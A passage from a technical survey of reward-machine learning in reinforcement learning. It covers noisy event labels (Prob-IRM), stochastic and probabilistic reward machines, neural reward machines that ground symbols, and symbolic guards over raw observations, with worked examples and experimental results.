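This is so low because the agent spends most of its steps away from a coffee machine, where any report is false. If 10,800 steps are spread evenly over the grid, the agent is at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor reports 198. It also gives 106 false reports on the other 10,600 steps, so 198 of its 304 reports are true. For the office, which has only one cell, the same calculation gives 0.48, so a report from a 99% accurate office sensor is more likely to be false than true.

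The result depends on the prior, which Parac and colleagues estimate from how often each event occurs in the environment. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee spends more than 2 in 108 steps at a coffee machine, so a prior based on the map would make reports of coffee look less reliable than they are.

The method also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode reached the goal, reached a dead end or was left unfinished. A person checking the robot's work could provide this information. The noise therefore affects only what the learner knows about the events along the way.

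### Turning an uncertain trace into weighted examples

ILASP needs concrete traces, so Prob-IRM samples ten from each episode. At each step of a trace, it includes each event with the probability that the noisy labelling function assigns to it. It then compresses the traces as ISA does.

Suppose the agent delivers coffee, the probability of coffee at the relevant step is 0.8, and the office sensor is perfect. About eight of the ten samples are c, o and two are just o. All ten come from a successful episode, so the learner receives c, o as a goal trace with a count of 8 and o as one with a count of 2. The second example is wrong, but whenever the agent enters the office without coffee, the learner receives o as an incomplete trace, and these examples soon outweigh the wrong one.

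Each distinct example carries a penalty, which the learner pays if its machine gets the example wrong. The penalty is proportional to

(k + 0.25 · k′) / n

where k is the number of times the example came up in sampling and n is the number of examples with the same outcome. Dividing by n prevents the most common outcome from dominating.

The number k′ counts the copies that Prob-IRM generates from its current machine. An agent with a good policy keeps to a few efficient routes, so other informative traces become rare, and the learner might treat them as noise. To prevent this, Prob-IRM lists every path through the current machine to the accepting or rejecting state and turns every subsequence of each path into a trace. The path A, B, C, D gives 15 traces, including the incomplete trace A, C, D. In a WaterWorld task with four colours, agents learned much faster with these examples. A wrong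 machine also generates wrong examples, which is a reason to give generated examples less weight.

### Trading fit against size

ILASP looks for the machine with the lowest sum of rule length and penalties for the examples it gets wrong. The user sets the total weight of the examples, which determines how readily the learner adds structure.

Parac and colleagues tested different total weights for the examples on the task of delivering coffee and mail. Each edge has a length of 2, plus 1 for each condition on it, so an edge with two conditions has a length of 4. If the examples have a total weight of 100, the learner adds this edge only if it corrects errors on more than 4% of that weight. With the default total of 3,200, the threshold is 0.125%. Totals of 100 and 200 gave machines that were too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher totals gave better results on average, but the results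 varied more between runs.

Prob-IRM also can't search as ISA does, by starting with a small machine and adding states until everything fits. With finite penalties, the solver can find a solution at any size by treating traces that don't fit as noise, so the search would stop too early. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start and relies on the penalty for extra rules to keep machines small. The resulting machine is not guaranteed to be consistent with the traces or minimal.

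### Acting on a belief over machine states

When labels are uncertain, the agent can't know which state the machine is in. It keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for every machine state, and updates it after each step:

b′(u′) = Σ over u and ℓ of P(ℓ) · b(u) · [δ(u, ℓ) = u′]

P(ℓ) is the probability of label ℓ at this step, and the bracket is 1 if ℓ takes the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. If the agent is almost certain that the machine is in u₀ and the 99% accurate sensor reports coffee, the belief becomes 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁. A neural network chooses the action based on this belief and the environment state.

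The training rewards also come from the belief. The agent receives a reward equal to the increase in its belief in the accepting state, minus the increase in its belief in the rejecting state. With a perfect office sensor, entering the office at this point gives a reward of about 0.65, whether or not the agent has coffee. The agent also receives a bonus for moving its belief towards states closer to the goal.

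Parac and colleagues took the update rule from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studies agents that already have the correct machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) also maintains a belief over machine states when a vision-language model supplies the labels, and calculates that belief from each event's true and false positive rates.

### Deciding when to relearn

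With noisy labels, a counterexample may only mean that a sensor failed. In Prob-IRM, the decision to relearn therefore depends on how well the machine predicts outcomes over many episodes.

At the end of an episode, the agent's belief implies a probability for each of the three outcomes. The error is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If the agent reached the goal, the error is 0.43 when its belief in the accepting state is 0.65, and 3.0 when that belief is 0.05. Prob-IRM calls ILASP again when the average error since the last relearning exceeds 0.6. If one episode in five had an error of 3.0 and the others had none, the average would reach this threshold.

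To prevent needless changes, Prob-IRM also waits for a minimum number of episodes between searches and adopts a new machine only if ILASP gives it a better score than the old one. With these rules, the exact threshold matters little; values between 0 and 2 led to similar performance on the task with coffee and mail. When the machine changes, the agent discards its policy and starts again.

### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

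Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with an agent given a hand-written reward machine, and with a recurrent neural network without one. They used five sets of ten random maps for each OfficeWorld task and five random seeds for each WaterWorld task. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy, except that when either coffee or mail could come first, both of those sensors were noisy.

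Parać and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. They explain that these figures are the probability that a detection is correct, and that the sensors are far more accurate than 0.9 or 0.8 would suggest. On a grid with two coffee machines, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right on about 99.5% of steps, while a sensor that is right on only 80% of steps would give a confidence of about 0.07.

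| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | as good as the hand-written machine, but slower to learn | good without noise, much worse with it | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail | about as good as the hand-written machine | good without noise, poor with it | failed |
| Visit A, B, C, D | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | solved only without noise | failed |
| Red, green, blue in order | close to the hand-written machine | good without noise, much worse with it | learned much more slowly |
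| Red before green, blue at any time | as good and as fast as the hand-written machine | worse with noise | slower, but solved it |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at every level | failed even without noise | no progress |

The comparison with ISA shows the harm of trusting every label, except in the last row, where ISA failed because the new training setup gave it many conflicting traces at once and its solver ran out of time. The recurrent network failed on the OfficeWorld tasks even without noise, so its results reflect the difficulty of learning from rare rewards more than the effect of noise. It also lacked the bonus for progress, but that can't explain the whole gap, because Prob-IRM reached similar final performance on the coffee task without the bonus.

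It is less clear how difficult the noise made the task. In one test, Prob-IRM treated every event with a probability above a threshold as certain. With a confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing, while a threshold of 0.7 worked well. The researchers say this was because the lower threshold identified every event correctly. That could not be true if one detection in five were false, as a confidence of 0.8 suggests, so the simulated sensors may have made fewer errors than that.

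A more realistic test used classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task. The classifiers missed some events and reported false ones. Their average F1 score, which combines both kinds of error into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Agents with Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than agents with the hand-written machine, but neither group learned to solve the task well, since even an accurate machine is of limited use when the agent can't tell whether it is about to break a decoration.

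When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM even did better than the hand-written machine because of how the two machines accumulate belief.

### Longer tasks and solver time

At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall with four places and dropped sharply with five.

Parac and colleagues attribute this to a lack of clean successful traces. If each event has a probability of 0.8, a sampled trace contains all the required events 51% of the time when there are three and 33% of the time when there are five. This decline alone seems too small to explain the sharp drop. Longer routes also leave more time for false reports, and an exploring agent completes long sequences less often.

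Noise also makes the solver's work harder. The table shows the share of total training time that ILASP used.

| Task | No noise, average | Confidence 0.8, average | Confidence 0.8, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Coffee and mail | 0.02% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| Visit A, B, C, D | 0.18% | 27% | 75% |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | 3.9% | 5.8% | 31% |

The number of examples grows during training, and ILASP has to prove that no machine has a better score. Parać and colleagues used tables of Q-values in the 2024 experiments. The coffee task with three noisy sensors did not finish within 24 hours at a confidence of 0.5, and they put the practical limit at about 0.75.

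### Repeated visits inflate the belief

Parac and colleagues describe an agent that reaches a coffee cell and then keeps walking into the wall beside it. The sensor reports coffee at every step. The belief that the agent has coffee rises from 0.65 after the first report to 0.88 after the second and 0.96 after the third, although the agent has not moved.

Li and colleagues had found the same problem with known machines. In their example, a robot must dig up gold but can't tell it from iron pyrite. If it digs k times in a cell that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold, the update gives a probability of 1 − 0.7^k that it has found some. After two digs this is 51%, but the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the correct probability is still 30%. Agents trained with this update learned to dig in the same cell repeatedly. In another task, a cleaning agent often stayed in the entrance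 hall while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

Whether 0.96 is too high for the coffee depends on why the sensor makes errors. If something about the cell causes the errors, three reports contain no more information than one. If every reading is independent, two reports already make coffee 99.5% likely, and 0.88 is too low. The update is wrong in both cases because it treats each step as another chance to pick up coffee, not as another reading of the same cell. It also can't undo an earlier report. If the sensor reports coffee and then nothing in the same cell, independent readings would cancel out and the probability should fall back to 2 in 108, but the belief stays at 0.65.

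Li and colleagues solve the problem by training a neural network to predict the machine state from the whole history. An agent using this network did almost as well as one with perfect labels. But the network learned from 2,000 episodes with the true labels and machine states, which Prob-IRM does not have. It would also need retraining whenever the machine changed. Parac and colleagues report that inflated belief had little effect in their experiments.

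### Relearning can go in circles

ISA's guarantee that relearning eventually stops depends on fitting every stored trace, so it doesn't apply to Prob-IRM. Parac and colleagues construct a case in which relearning never ends, even with perfect sensors. In this case, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, the examples have a total weight of 10, and an edge adds a penalty of 6.

1. The agent reaches A. Ignoring this trace would cost 10, so the learner adds an edge for A.
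2. The agent reaches B. Each trace now has a weight of 5. A second edge would cost 6, so the learner ignores B.
3. The agent reaches A and then B again. Once B has enough of the weight, a machine with only an edge for B scores better than one with only an edge for A, and the learner switches.
4. If the agent then reaches A often enough, the learner switches back.

The correct machine needs both edges and has a penalty of 12. The better of the two one-edge machines has a penalty of at most 11, which is 6 plus the weight of the traces it ignores. The total weight of the traces stays at 10 however much data the agent collects, so the correct machine is never selected. This seems a more serious problem than the switching, which soon becomes rare because the tenth relearning needs seven new traces and the hundredth needs about 500 million.

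A larger total weight solves this example. With the default of 3,200, the penalty for ignoring half of the successful traces would be far larger than the penalty for a second edge. But an event that matters in only a tiny share of traces can still carry too little weight to justify its own edge.

### Estimating the labelling function instead

Verginis and colleagues keep an exact learner and try to correct its labels. Their method assumes that the events in a cell never change, so it can combine repeated readings of a cell. For every cell and event, the agent stores a probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after each reading. If the errors are independent, this avoids both faults of Prob-IRM's belief update. A second report of coffee raises its probability to 99.5%, and a contradictory reading lowers it again.

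The method updates one copy of these probabilities with every reading and keeps another fixed while JIRP learns from it. JIRP treats each event with a probability of at least 0.5 in the fixed copy as true. After each episode, if the two copies differ by more than a small threshold, the method replaces the fixed copy with the current one and discards the machine, the Q-values and all counterexamples. It must restart because the stored traces contain labels that no longer match the agent's beliefs.

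The policy converges to an optimal one if the estimated labels become correct after finitely many episodes and the episodes are as long as JIRP's theorem requires. For the labels to become correct, a sensor must respond differently when an event is present than when it is absent, but it does not have to be accurate. In an OfficeWorld task, an agent with a sensor that was always wrong learned as fast as one with a perfect sensor, because the error rates were known and the method could reverse every reading.

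The researchers also tested the method on 75 house floor plans from the HouseExpo dataset. The agent had to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. With four different sensor models, the median run solved the task after 40,000 to 49,000 steps. Without updates to the initial random labels, the median was 189,900 steps, excluding 12 floor plans on which the solver took too long. Correcting the labels required only two to seven restarts on average. One reason may be that the algorithm gives the agent a reading for every cell at every step, whereas most robots can't see the whole building.

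Machines with more than seven states took too long to infer. While the labels are still wrong, there may be no consistent machine, so the user also has to limit the number of states to stop the solver from searching for ever larger machines.

Parać and colleagues object that the method can't be used if the layout changes between episodes, because a cell that held coffee in one episode may be empty in the next. Prob-IRM doesn't store a map, so it can train on many layouts and in WaterWorld, where the balls keep moving. However, it doesn't use the information in repeated readings. No experiment has compared the two methods. Parać and colleagues suggest that they could be combined, but keeping track of repeated visits is difficult in a continuous environment, where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

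## Learning when the reward itself is random (stochastic reward machines)

Rewards can vary even when every event detector is correct. A customer may tip differently for the same coffee, or the price of gold may change between two visits to a market. Parac and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one their method, Prob-IRM, addresses, in which labels may be wrong. Other methods learn machines whose rewards or transitions are random, and in those methods the agent knows exactly which events occurred.

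Suppose a coffee delivery earns a random amount between 0.9 and 1.1, and the agent has collected four traces:

| Trace | Final reward |
|---|---|
| c, o | 0.9 |
| c, blank, o | 1.0 |
| c, blank, blank, o | 1.1 |
| o | 0 |

The task needs two states, but an exact learner such as JIRP needs four. Each state can give only one reward for {o}, so four different amounts require four states. The learned machine counts the blank labels after the coffee, although they have nothing to do with the reward. A hundred deliveries with a hundred different rewards would require at least a hundred states. If the agent repeated a trace exactly and earned a different amount, no reward machine would fit both results.

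### Machines that output distributions

Corazza, Gavran and Neider solve this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025; a shorter version appeared at a conference in 2022). A stochastic reward machine has the same parts (U, u₀, δ, σ) as an ordinary one, but σ returns a probability distribution, and the environment draws the reward from it. The next machine state still depends only on the current state and the label. In the coffee example, the machine outputs the uniform distribution between 0.9 and 1.1 when it reads {o} in u₁, and two states are enough again.

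QRM still converges with such a machine, because Q-learning works with random rewards as long as their distribution depends only on the current step. Corazza and colleagues also prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if they predict the same average reward after every label sequence. So the learner has to find the right states, transitions and average rewards, but not the shape of each reward distribution.

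### Fitting a machine within a noise bound

Their algorithm, SRMI (stochastic reward machine inference), needs to know how noisy the rewards are. The user supplies a bound ε, which is half the width of the widest reward distribution. In the coffee example, ε is 0.1. A trace contradicts the hypothesis machine if any reward differs from the predicted mean by more than ε. SRMI then does the following:

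1. It tries to fit all stored counterexamples by changing only the machine's means.
2. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits them.
3. It re-estimates the means from all traces that fit the machine, including those that were never counterexamples.
4. It resets the Q-values, and the agent resumes acting.

The search extends JIRP's formula. For each state u and label ℓ, a real number mean(u, ℓ) replaces the variables that selected an exact reward. If the machine is in u when the agent receives reward r for ℓ, the formula requires

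|mean(u, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε

The researchers use Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables.

Suppose the agent has seen c, o with a final reward of 0.9 and o with a reward of 0. With one state, the mean for o would have to be within 0.1 of both rewards, which is impossible, so the solver finds a machine with two states. SRMI sets the mean for a delivery to 0.9, the only amount seen so far. If c, o then earns 1.1, the prediction is off by 0.2, so the trace is a counterexample. A mean of 1.0 fits both deliveries, so SRMI keeps the transitions and changes only the mean. In general, rewards can share a transition if the largest and smallest are at most 2ε apart.

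SRMI estimates a transition's mean reward as the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards seen on it, because the ordinary average could contradict the data. For deliveries that earned 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, the midpoint is 1.0, but the average is 1.05, which is more than 0.1 away from the first reward. The midpoint is a good estimate only if the noise is symmetric. For skewed noise, SRMI keeps a second copy of the machine with ordinary averages. The agent learns its policy from this copy and uses the original to detect counterexamples.

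SRMI gives every transition a reward range of the same width, so even a step that always earns exactly 0 gets a range from −0.1 to 0.1 in the coffee example. A reader of the learned machine can see what each step earns on average, but not which rewards vary. This weakens Corazza and colleagues' argument that modelling the noise makes a task easier to interpret.

A theorem guarantees that SRMI converges to the correct means and an optimal policy if it has the same exponentially long episodes as JIRP, the noise meets a condition, and ε is exact. If ε is too small, SRMI has to add states to explain noise, as JIRP does. If ε is too large, an error in a mean can go unnoticed. For example, if ε = 0.2 and the first delivery earned 0.95, the machine accepts any reward from 0.75 to 1.15. No later delivery contradicts it, so the mean stays at 0.95 unless a counterexample elsewhere prompts a new estimate.

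### When noise hides a difference between rewards

The condition on the noise is that any two reward distributions that fit into the same interval of width 2ε must have the same mean. Corazza and colleagues give a counterexample in which one distribution is uniform between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other between 0 and 1, so ε is 0.5. Both fit into the interval from 0 to 1, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5. If tea deliveries earned the first and coffee deliveries the second, SRMI could treat the two drinks as equivalent and never observe a reward inconsistent with that.

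The condition also applies to steps that earn nothing. Suppose a coffee delivery earns between 0 and 1, and entering the office without coffee earns 0. A one-state machine that predicts a mean of 0.5 for the office is never off by more than 0.5, so SRMI returns this machine. The agent then walks straight to the office, earns 0 every time, and never finds a counterexample.

Corazza and colleagues are convinced that many practical tasks meet the condition. It plausibly holds for sensor readings or prices that vary a little around clearly different values, but it fails for a task whose reward is 1 or 0 by chance.

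### Why not average the rewards first?

Corazza and colleagues tested a simpler baseline that removes the noise before learning the machine. The agent repeats each counterexample until it has enough samples, averages the rewards at each step, and merges averages that appear to estimate the same mean. JIRP's method can then infer an ordinary reward machine.

The weakness is that the agent has to reproduce whole trajectories on demand. If each step goes as planned 90% of the time, the agent reproduces a 20-step trajectory in about 12% of attempts, so collecting 20 samples takes about 165 attempts. SRMI avoids this repetition by learning from each trace as it comes.

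The researchers compared SRMI, this baseline and JIRP in two environments, with ten runs each. In Mining, the agent must find equipment, collect gold or platinum, and take it to a market while avoiding traps. The ore's purity and the market price make the payment random. With 20 repetitions per counterexample, the baseline reached an optimal policy more slowly than SRMI. JIRP timed out while trying to infer larger and larger machines.

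In Harvest, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The field's condition changes randomly between good, medium and bad, and its condition at harvest determines the average reward. Each label records the whole step, including the field's condition before and after, so the agent rarely sees the same trace twice. SRMI learned an optimal policy. The baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples of a trace, and JIRP timed out again.

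Without noise, all three methods did equally well in both environments, so SRMI's tolerance for noise did not slow it down. SRMI also clearly outperformed a double deep Q-network that received the last 200 labels and a hierarchical method that was given the structure of the true machine. The experiments do not show how SRMI performs with a wrong noise bound.

### Machines with random transitions

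In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021) make the transitions random instead of the rewards. A probabilistic reward machine in state u that reads label ℓ moves to state u′ with probability τ(u, ℓ, u′). Each transition has a fixed reward from a finite set.

In their example, the coffee machine produces weak coffee 10% of the time, and the office rejects it. In the reward machine the researchers wrote, c leads to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 and a "weak coffee" state with probability 0.1. Both transitions earn 0, so the agent cannot tell which state the reward machine is in until it delivers the coffee.

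In the learned machine, the randomness is in the delivery. Collecting coffee always leads to the same state, and delivering it earns a reward of 1 with an estimated probability of 0.91 and 0 otherwise. The agent can always work out the machine's state from the labels and rewards it has seen. Dohmen and colleagues call such a machine reward-deterministic, and their algorithm always produces one. The learned machine has four states instead of the original five.

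Dohmen and colleagues also prove that an ordinary reward machine can represent the same task if the environment's state includes the random choices. For an environment with m states and a probabilistic reward machine with n states, their construction gives an environment with mn states and a reward machine with on the order of 2ⁿ states. They describe this exponential growth as necessary, but they prove only that a machine of this size is sufficient.

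### Adapting L\* to random answers

In ordinary L\*, one answer fills a cell of the observation table. When the same sequence can earn 1 on one run and 0 on another, the learner has to compare frequencies. Dohmen and colleagues adapt a method for learning models of random systems from *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019).

Each cell now stores how often each reward occurred, for example 91 times 1 and 9 times 0. The rows are histories of labels and rewards. Two cells with N and N′ samples count as different if the frequency of some reward differs by more than

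(√(1/N) + √(1/N′)) · √(½ · ln(2/C))

where C is usually 1/M³ and M is the total number of samples so far. Suppose M is 100,000. To distinguish a delivery that succeeds 90% of the time from one that never succeeds, the test needs 87 samples of each. To distinguish success rates of 90% and 80%, it needs about 7,050 of each.

With limited data, compatibility no longer divides the rows into distinct groups. A row with a success rate of 80% may be compatible with one at 85%, and that row with one at 90%, even though the 80% and 90% rows are incompatible. The learner therefore chooses the rows with the most data as representatives and assigns every other row to a compatible representative. Each representative, together with the last reward, becomes a state of the machine.

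The agent answers membership queries as in AFRAI-RL, using artificial rewards to learn to produce the queried sequence, but it repeats each query a fixed number of times to collect frequencies. For an equivalence query, it acts on the hypothesis until it sees a sequence of labels and rewards that is impossible under the hypothesis. Transitions with too little data lead to a special failure state, and reaching that state also counts as a counterexample. If the agent finds no counterexample within a set number of episodes, the algorithm stops.

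Tappler and colleagues also compare the predicted probabilities with the stored frequencies during an equivalence query. The version for reward machines lacks this check, so a hypothesis that allows every reward that occurs can pass the query even if its probabilities are wrong.

Dohmen and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges in the limit if episodes last at least k² + 1 steps, where k is the number of states in the true machine. For four states, this is 17 steps. The bound makes sense if the agent can produce any label at any time. But the required length must also depend on the environment, because 17 steps cannot be enough in a grid where the coffee machine and the office are 20 steps apart.

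In small tests, the algorithm consistently learned the machines in under a minute on a laptop. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of states but only linearly with the number of transitions. Larger environments made little difference when every label was available everywhere. When some labels became rare, the algorithm struggled to learn correct machines because it cannot distinguish impossible label sequences from those it has not tried. The researchers suggest using an oracle to identify which label sequences the environment can produce.

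### What each kind of machine can represent

Three ways of paying for coffee show how the two approaches differ:

| Reward for a delivery | Stochastic reward machine | Probabilistic reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount from 0.9 to 1.1 | Two states, and SRMI can learn them | Possible only if the amounts are rounded |
| 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | Two states, but SRMI merges them | Four states, and sampling L\* can learn them |
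| 1 if the coffee is still hot, with a 10% chance of going cold at each step | No finite machine is exact | Four states, but sampling L\* cannot learn them exactly |

In the last row, a delivery after k further steps earns 1 with probability 0.9ᵏ. A probabilistic reward machine needs only a "hot" state, a "cold" state, and states for before and after. But a machine whose current state the agent can always work out needs a different state for every k. Sampling L\* produces only machines of this second kind, so it would keep adding states as more data revealed smaller differences. The convergence proof does not cover this task because it relies on a result by Tappler and colleagues for models in which each output determines the next state.

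SRMI needs far less data than sampling L\* when its condition holds. If deliveries earn between 0.9 and 1.1, one delivery and one visit to the office without coffee are enough to show that the machine needs two states, because SRMI uses the bound on the noise. Comparing frequencies would take dozens or thousands of samples. But if two rewards share the same range and differ only in how often each amount occurs, SRMI cannot distinguish them however much data it has, while sampling L\* eventually can. Neither paper compares the two methods experimentally.

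Later theoretical work combines the two models. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, the machine has random transitions and also outputs reward distributions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) gives an algorithm whose regret bound is √H times smaller than the best earlier bound for ordinary reward machines, where H is the episode length. With 100-step episodes, the bound is ten times smaller. But the guarantee applies only after H³O³A² steps, where O is the number of observations and A the number of actions. For episodes of that length in OfficeWorld, which has 108 cells and four actions, this is about 2 × 10¹³ steps.

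## Learning the events as well as the machine (neural and symbolic reward machines)

Most of the learners described so far use a list of events that a person chose. Parac and colleagues allow event detectors to make mistakes, but they still start with one detector for each event on the list. If the list is wrong, the task can become much slower to learn, or impossible.

### What a fixed list of events costs

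Suppose coffee is missing from the list in OfficeWorld. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and walks down two cells to the office. The labels are {}, {}, {}, {}, {o}, and the agent earns a reward of 1. On another trip, it steps down to (4,5), back up, and then down two cells to the office. The labels are the same, but the agent earns 0.

No machine can fit both traces, so JIRP would keep adding states and never stop. A learner that allows random rewards would find a machine, but that machine would model the effect of the coffee as random, and the agent would stop fetching coffee.

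A long list of events is less likely to have a gap, but each extra event doubles the number of possible labels. For a machine with four states, increasing the events from eight to twenty raises the number of transition variables in JIRP's formula from 4,096 to about 16.8 million. ISA's formulas grow more slowly, but irrelevant events slow its solver too.

### Training an event detector through the machine

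In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) study an agent that has the correct machine but can't recognise the events in it. For example, the machine may require the agent to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, but the agent hasn't learned what any of them looks like. The researchers use only the rewards to train a neural network to connect such symbols to raw observations, which is called symbol grounding.

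Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires an error that varies smoothly, whereas an ordinary reward machine jumps from one state to another. A neural reward machine therefore keeps a probability for every state:

pₜ = detector(sₜ)

qₜ = Σ over events i of pₜ[i] · qₜ₋₁Tᵢ

rₜ = qₜR

Here pₜ gives the probability of each event at step t, qₜ the probability of each machine state, and rₜ the probability of each possible reward. The table Tᵢ has a 1 wherever event i leads from the row's state to the column's state, and R gives the reward for each state. Exactly one event occurs at each step, and "nothing here" counts as an event. The middle line is Prob-IRM's belief update, except that the prediction error also trains the detector.

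Suppose a coffee task has two pictures, one of the coffee machine and one of the office. A half-trained detector gives the first picture a probability of 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for nothing, so the reward machine is in its "has coffee" state with probability 0.6. The detector gives the second picture 0.5 for the office and 0.5 for nothing. The predicted probability of a reward is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the agent receives the reward, the error is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Raising the first picture's coffee probability to 0.7 would raise the prediction to 0.35, and raising the second's office probability to 0.6 instead would raise it to 0.36. Gradient descent therefore increases both probabilities, although nobody labelled either picture.

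In a long episode, a single reward at the end gives little information about which of the earlier pictures mattered. Umili and colleagues found that these sparse rewards train the detector poorly, so they also reward the agent for getting closer to the goal state. But calculating these extra rewards requires knowing when the events occur. That is easy in a simulator, but a robot would need the detector it is trying to learn.

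The experiments used a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent saw either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel picture. Over five runs per task, agents with a learned detector got almost as much reward as agents with the true one, especially when they saw coordinates. Agents with a recurrent network and no reward machine usually did much worse, but they had less information because they were not given the task.

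### When two events can trade places

If the task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, a detector that labels every pickaxe as a door and every door as a pickaxe still predicts every reward correctly, so no amount of experience with this task can correct it. Umili and colleagues call such a renaming an unremovable reasoning shortcut, because it depends on the task and not on the data.

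In this task, the three required objects can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways. The gem and the empty cell have no effect, so the detector may call each either "gem" or "empty", which gives another 2 × 2 = 4 options. That makes 24 mappings, including the correct one, out of 5⁵ = 3,125. Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds all such mappings, usually in less than a second, while checking mappings one by one took about seven minutes. Their simpler tasks had 27 on average. Tasks that also prohibited some objects had 6, because a prohibited object can't exchange names with a required one.

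A detector that swaps two events does no harm in the task it was trained on. The mistake appears when somebody reuses the detector for a new task. For example, if the new task is to visit the pickaxe before the door and the detector swaps the two, the agent goes to the door first.

More tasks can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose the same detector must predict the rewards for "pickaxe, then door, then lava". The order fixes the names of those three objects, which reduces the 24 mappings to 4. Adding the task "gem, then door" distinguishes the gem from the empty cell, leaving only the correct mapping.

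### Training one detector on many tasks

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 10,000 training tasks. Each task is a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences, such as "avoid lava until you have reached the egg". A program translates each formula into a machine in advance, and all the machines share one detector. The agent receives 1 for completing a task, −1 for violating it and 0 otherwise.

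Training uses episodes that ended in a reward or a penalty. It also uses unrewarded episodes in which the detector's events implied that the agent had completed or violated the task, since the detector must have made a mistake there.

The researchers tested the method in a grid of objects similar to the one above and in FlatWorld, where the agent moves continuously among coloured circles. The layout changed in every episode, so the detector could not just memorise positions. They compared the method with an agent that had the true detector and with an earlier method by Kuo and colleagues, which builds a network for each task out of smaller networks for its events and logical operators. The table shows the average reward per episode, where 1 means the agent always succeeded. Training did not include the longer or additional sequences.

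| Tasks | Learned detector | True detector | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: several sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid: longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid: sequences with a prohibition | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid: longer sequences with a prohibition | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| FlatWorld: several sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld: additional sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
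| FlatWorld: sequences with a prohibition | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

In the grid, the detector reached its final accuracy within a million frames, or 5% of the training run. It learned faster on tasks with a prohibition, because each violation gave an immediate penalty. In FlatWorld, it was more than 95% accurate even on the tasks that every agent failed. Those failures included the agent with the true detector, so the difficulty was in learning to act rather than in recognising events.

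This method needs far more information about the tasks than JIRP or ISA, which receive no machine. It also assumes that every event depends only on the agent's location.

### Learning the detector and the machine together

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* drops the assumption that the agent is given the machine. It treats the entries of T and R as weights and trains them by gradient descent along with the detector. These entries are probabilities, and a temperature parameter pushes them towards 0 or 1, so the learned machine resembles an ordinary one. The user chooses only how many events and states the model may have.

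The researchers used environments and tasks similar to those of Umili and colleagues. Their agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks with a prohibition. Allowing 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. But the model received the true number of events, five, which users often wouldn't know. The published results are training rewards, so they don't show whether the learned machines matched the true ones.

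Learning both the event detector and the machine makes the naming problem worse. A fixed machine that requires coffee before the office prevents the learner from exchanging their names. If the machine is also learned, the learner can swap coffee and office in both the detector and the machine without changing any predicted reward. With five events and five states, including a fixed initial state, each solution has 5! × 4! = 2,880 equivalent labelings. An agent can act equally well with any of them, but a person reading the machine sees only that, for example, event 3 must come before event 1.

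A learner cannot tell from rewards alone which name belongs to which event. If the detector already separates the events correctly, one labelled picture of each is enough to name them. A user could also supply part of the machine with its usual event names. Shehab and colleagues learn labels from an expert's policy and fix the label of one environment state in advance. This rules out some of the solutions that differ only in their names, but it does not give the label a meaning.

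### Formulas over raw observations

Krug and Neider replace events with formulas about the agent's observations. In their symbolic reward machines, the condition on an edge, called a guard, might be

3 ≤ x < 4 and 6 ≤ y < 7

which describes the coffee cell at (3,6).

Their algorithm, LSRM, follows the same loop as JIRP, but its counterexamples contain raw observations instead of labels. In the simpler version, the user supplies a list of possible guards. In the other, the user supplies only a template, such as a box with unknown limits, and the solver Z3 chooses the limits, transitions and rewards together. To keep the machine deterministic, a guard holds only when the observation matches its own template and none of the others available in that state. The user also sets the number of guards per state.

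In the coffee task, the limits would be loose at first. After one successful trip and one walk straight to the office, a box covering the whole left side of the map could stand for the coffee machine. If the agent then visited another cell on that side, but not the coffee machine, before entering the office, it would earn 0 and the solver would have to shrink the box.

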